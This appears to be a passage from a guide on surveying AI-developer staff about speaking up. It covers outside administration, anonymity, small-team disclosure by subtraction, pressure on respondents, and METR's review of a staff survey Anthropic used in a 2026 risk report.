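Following up with a sample of non-respondents is better than guessing how they would answer. In a research division of 400, 240 people answer the survey and 160 do not. An outside interviewer picks 40 of the 160 at random and reaches 32, of whom 16 say they would speak up. The share of the 40 who would speak up is therefore between 40% and 60%, depending on the eight who were not reached. If the 40 are typical of the 160, the share for the whole division is between 67% and 75%. Sampling error widens that range by about five points at each end, but it is still much narrower than the range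 of 51% to 91% without the follow-up.

The interviewer has to know who has not answered, so an outside firm should keep the list of who has responded separate from the answers. The firm should also contact people who left in the past year, because a survey of current staff misses anyone who resigned in frustration. The calculation assumes that everyone answers honestly, which a high response rate does not ensure.

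### Running the survey without exposing anyone

An outside firm should run the survey and report to a board committee. If Compliance runs it, the team is assessing its own channel, and staff may doubt that their answers are anonymous. NHS England, which leads the health service, used the outside firm IQVIA to survey its own staff in 2025 and got a 66% completion rate (NHS England, 2026). Charities can survey staff without a developer's help, but companies may object. Transformer reported that AIWI received a cease-and-desist letter after asking a technology company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblower channels.

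Staff should be able to answer on a personal device and a private network, as AIWI recommends for its own survey. The surveyor also needs to explain exactly what it records. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" but also says it monitors metadata on survey completion to detect false respondents. The two statements may refer to different data, but an engineer worried about being identified could reasonably want to know what data each one covers.

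Small teams need more protection. Many organisations publish results only for groups of at least ten, but readers can sometimes work out the withheld results by subtraction. Suppose 30 people in a department answer and 24 say they would speak up. The developer publishes that total and the results for two teams, 14 out of 14 and 10 out of 11, but withholds the result for a team of five. The two published teams account for all 24, so readers can tell that nobody in the team of five said they would speak up. The surveyor should check for this before releasing any results, and should not show written comments to managers, who may recognise the writer's style or the facts described.

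Combining all teams' survey results protects respondents' anonymity but can hide a low score in the team that matters most. At a developer where 450 of 500 respondents (90%) say they would speak up, only 18 of the 40 who test models for dangerous abilities (45%) might say the same. NHS results also vary widely between groups of staff. In 2025, 70% of staff at community trusts felt safe to speak up about anything, compared with 54% at ambulance trusts. The ambulance figure had risen by three points since 2021, while the national figure had fallen by two. Nuffield Trust's *Safety culture in the NHS* reports that 81% of nurses and midwives felt secure raising clinical concerns in 2024, about nine points above the average for all trust staff.

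If a small team's survey results are worrying, the surveyor can describe them to the board committee in confidence and without percentages, for example "staff in one testing group doubt that executives read their reports". The committee should then look for the cause in records and interviews across several teams, so that managers do not start guessing who complained. It should also compare new staff with long-serving staff, since the National Guardian's Office found that people who had worked in the NHS longer were less confident about speaking up.

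Managers may press staff to answer favourably if the results have consequences. The healthcare regulator uses the NHS survey to monitor compliance with safety and quality standards, and the EU's Code of Practice treats favourable anonymous surveys as a sign of a healthy risk culture. Staff may also answer favourably to protect the value of their shares, or exaggerate a problem to get it fixed. A useful final question is "Did anyone suggest how you should answer?" The auditor should also read any messages that managers sent about the survey while it was open.

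### How METR assessed an Anthropic staff survey

METR's criticism of an Anthropic staff survey is a good guide to reviewing such surveys as evidence, although that one covered a model's abilities, not speaking up. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied mainly on the answers of 16 staff to conclude that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

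The most serious fault was that the lowest probability staff could choose for the model being able to do the job within three months was "<50%". Someone who thought the chance was 40% had to tick the same box as someone who thought it was close to zero. METR recommended adding an option such as less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage. A speak-up survey has the same fault if an engineer who would probably report a problem and one who certainly would must both choose "likely".

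METR also thought the wording could encourage answers that made the model look less capable. Staff read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for ruling a level of capability in or out, and the table with the crucial question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". A developer would make a similar mistake if it asked staff to help demonstrate its strong speak-up culture.

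Five people gave answers that implied a higher risk, and Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify. Anthropic said they had been considering a different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR warned that people may feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation than in a survey. METR had no reason to think this had happened here, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. Following up this way would be much worse in a speak-up survey, because the company would have to know who had admitted being afraid.

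Anthropic reported that none of the five participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of them never directly answered the question. METR considered this miscount a significant issue and expected Anthropic to correct it. An auditor can catch similar errors by asking for the original answers, with blanks and later changes marked.

METR also wanted a larger sample. If 16 people chosen at random from a large workforce all said they would report a concern, the share who would not could still be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, because its own tests and months of public use of the model supported that conclusion. Similar support for a favourable speak-up survey would come from concerns traced to a decision-maker and from former staff who say their concerns reached one.
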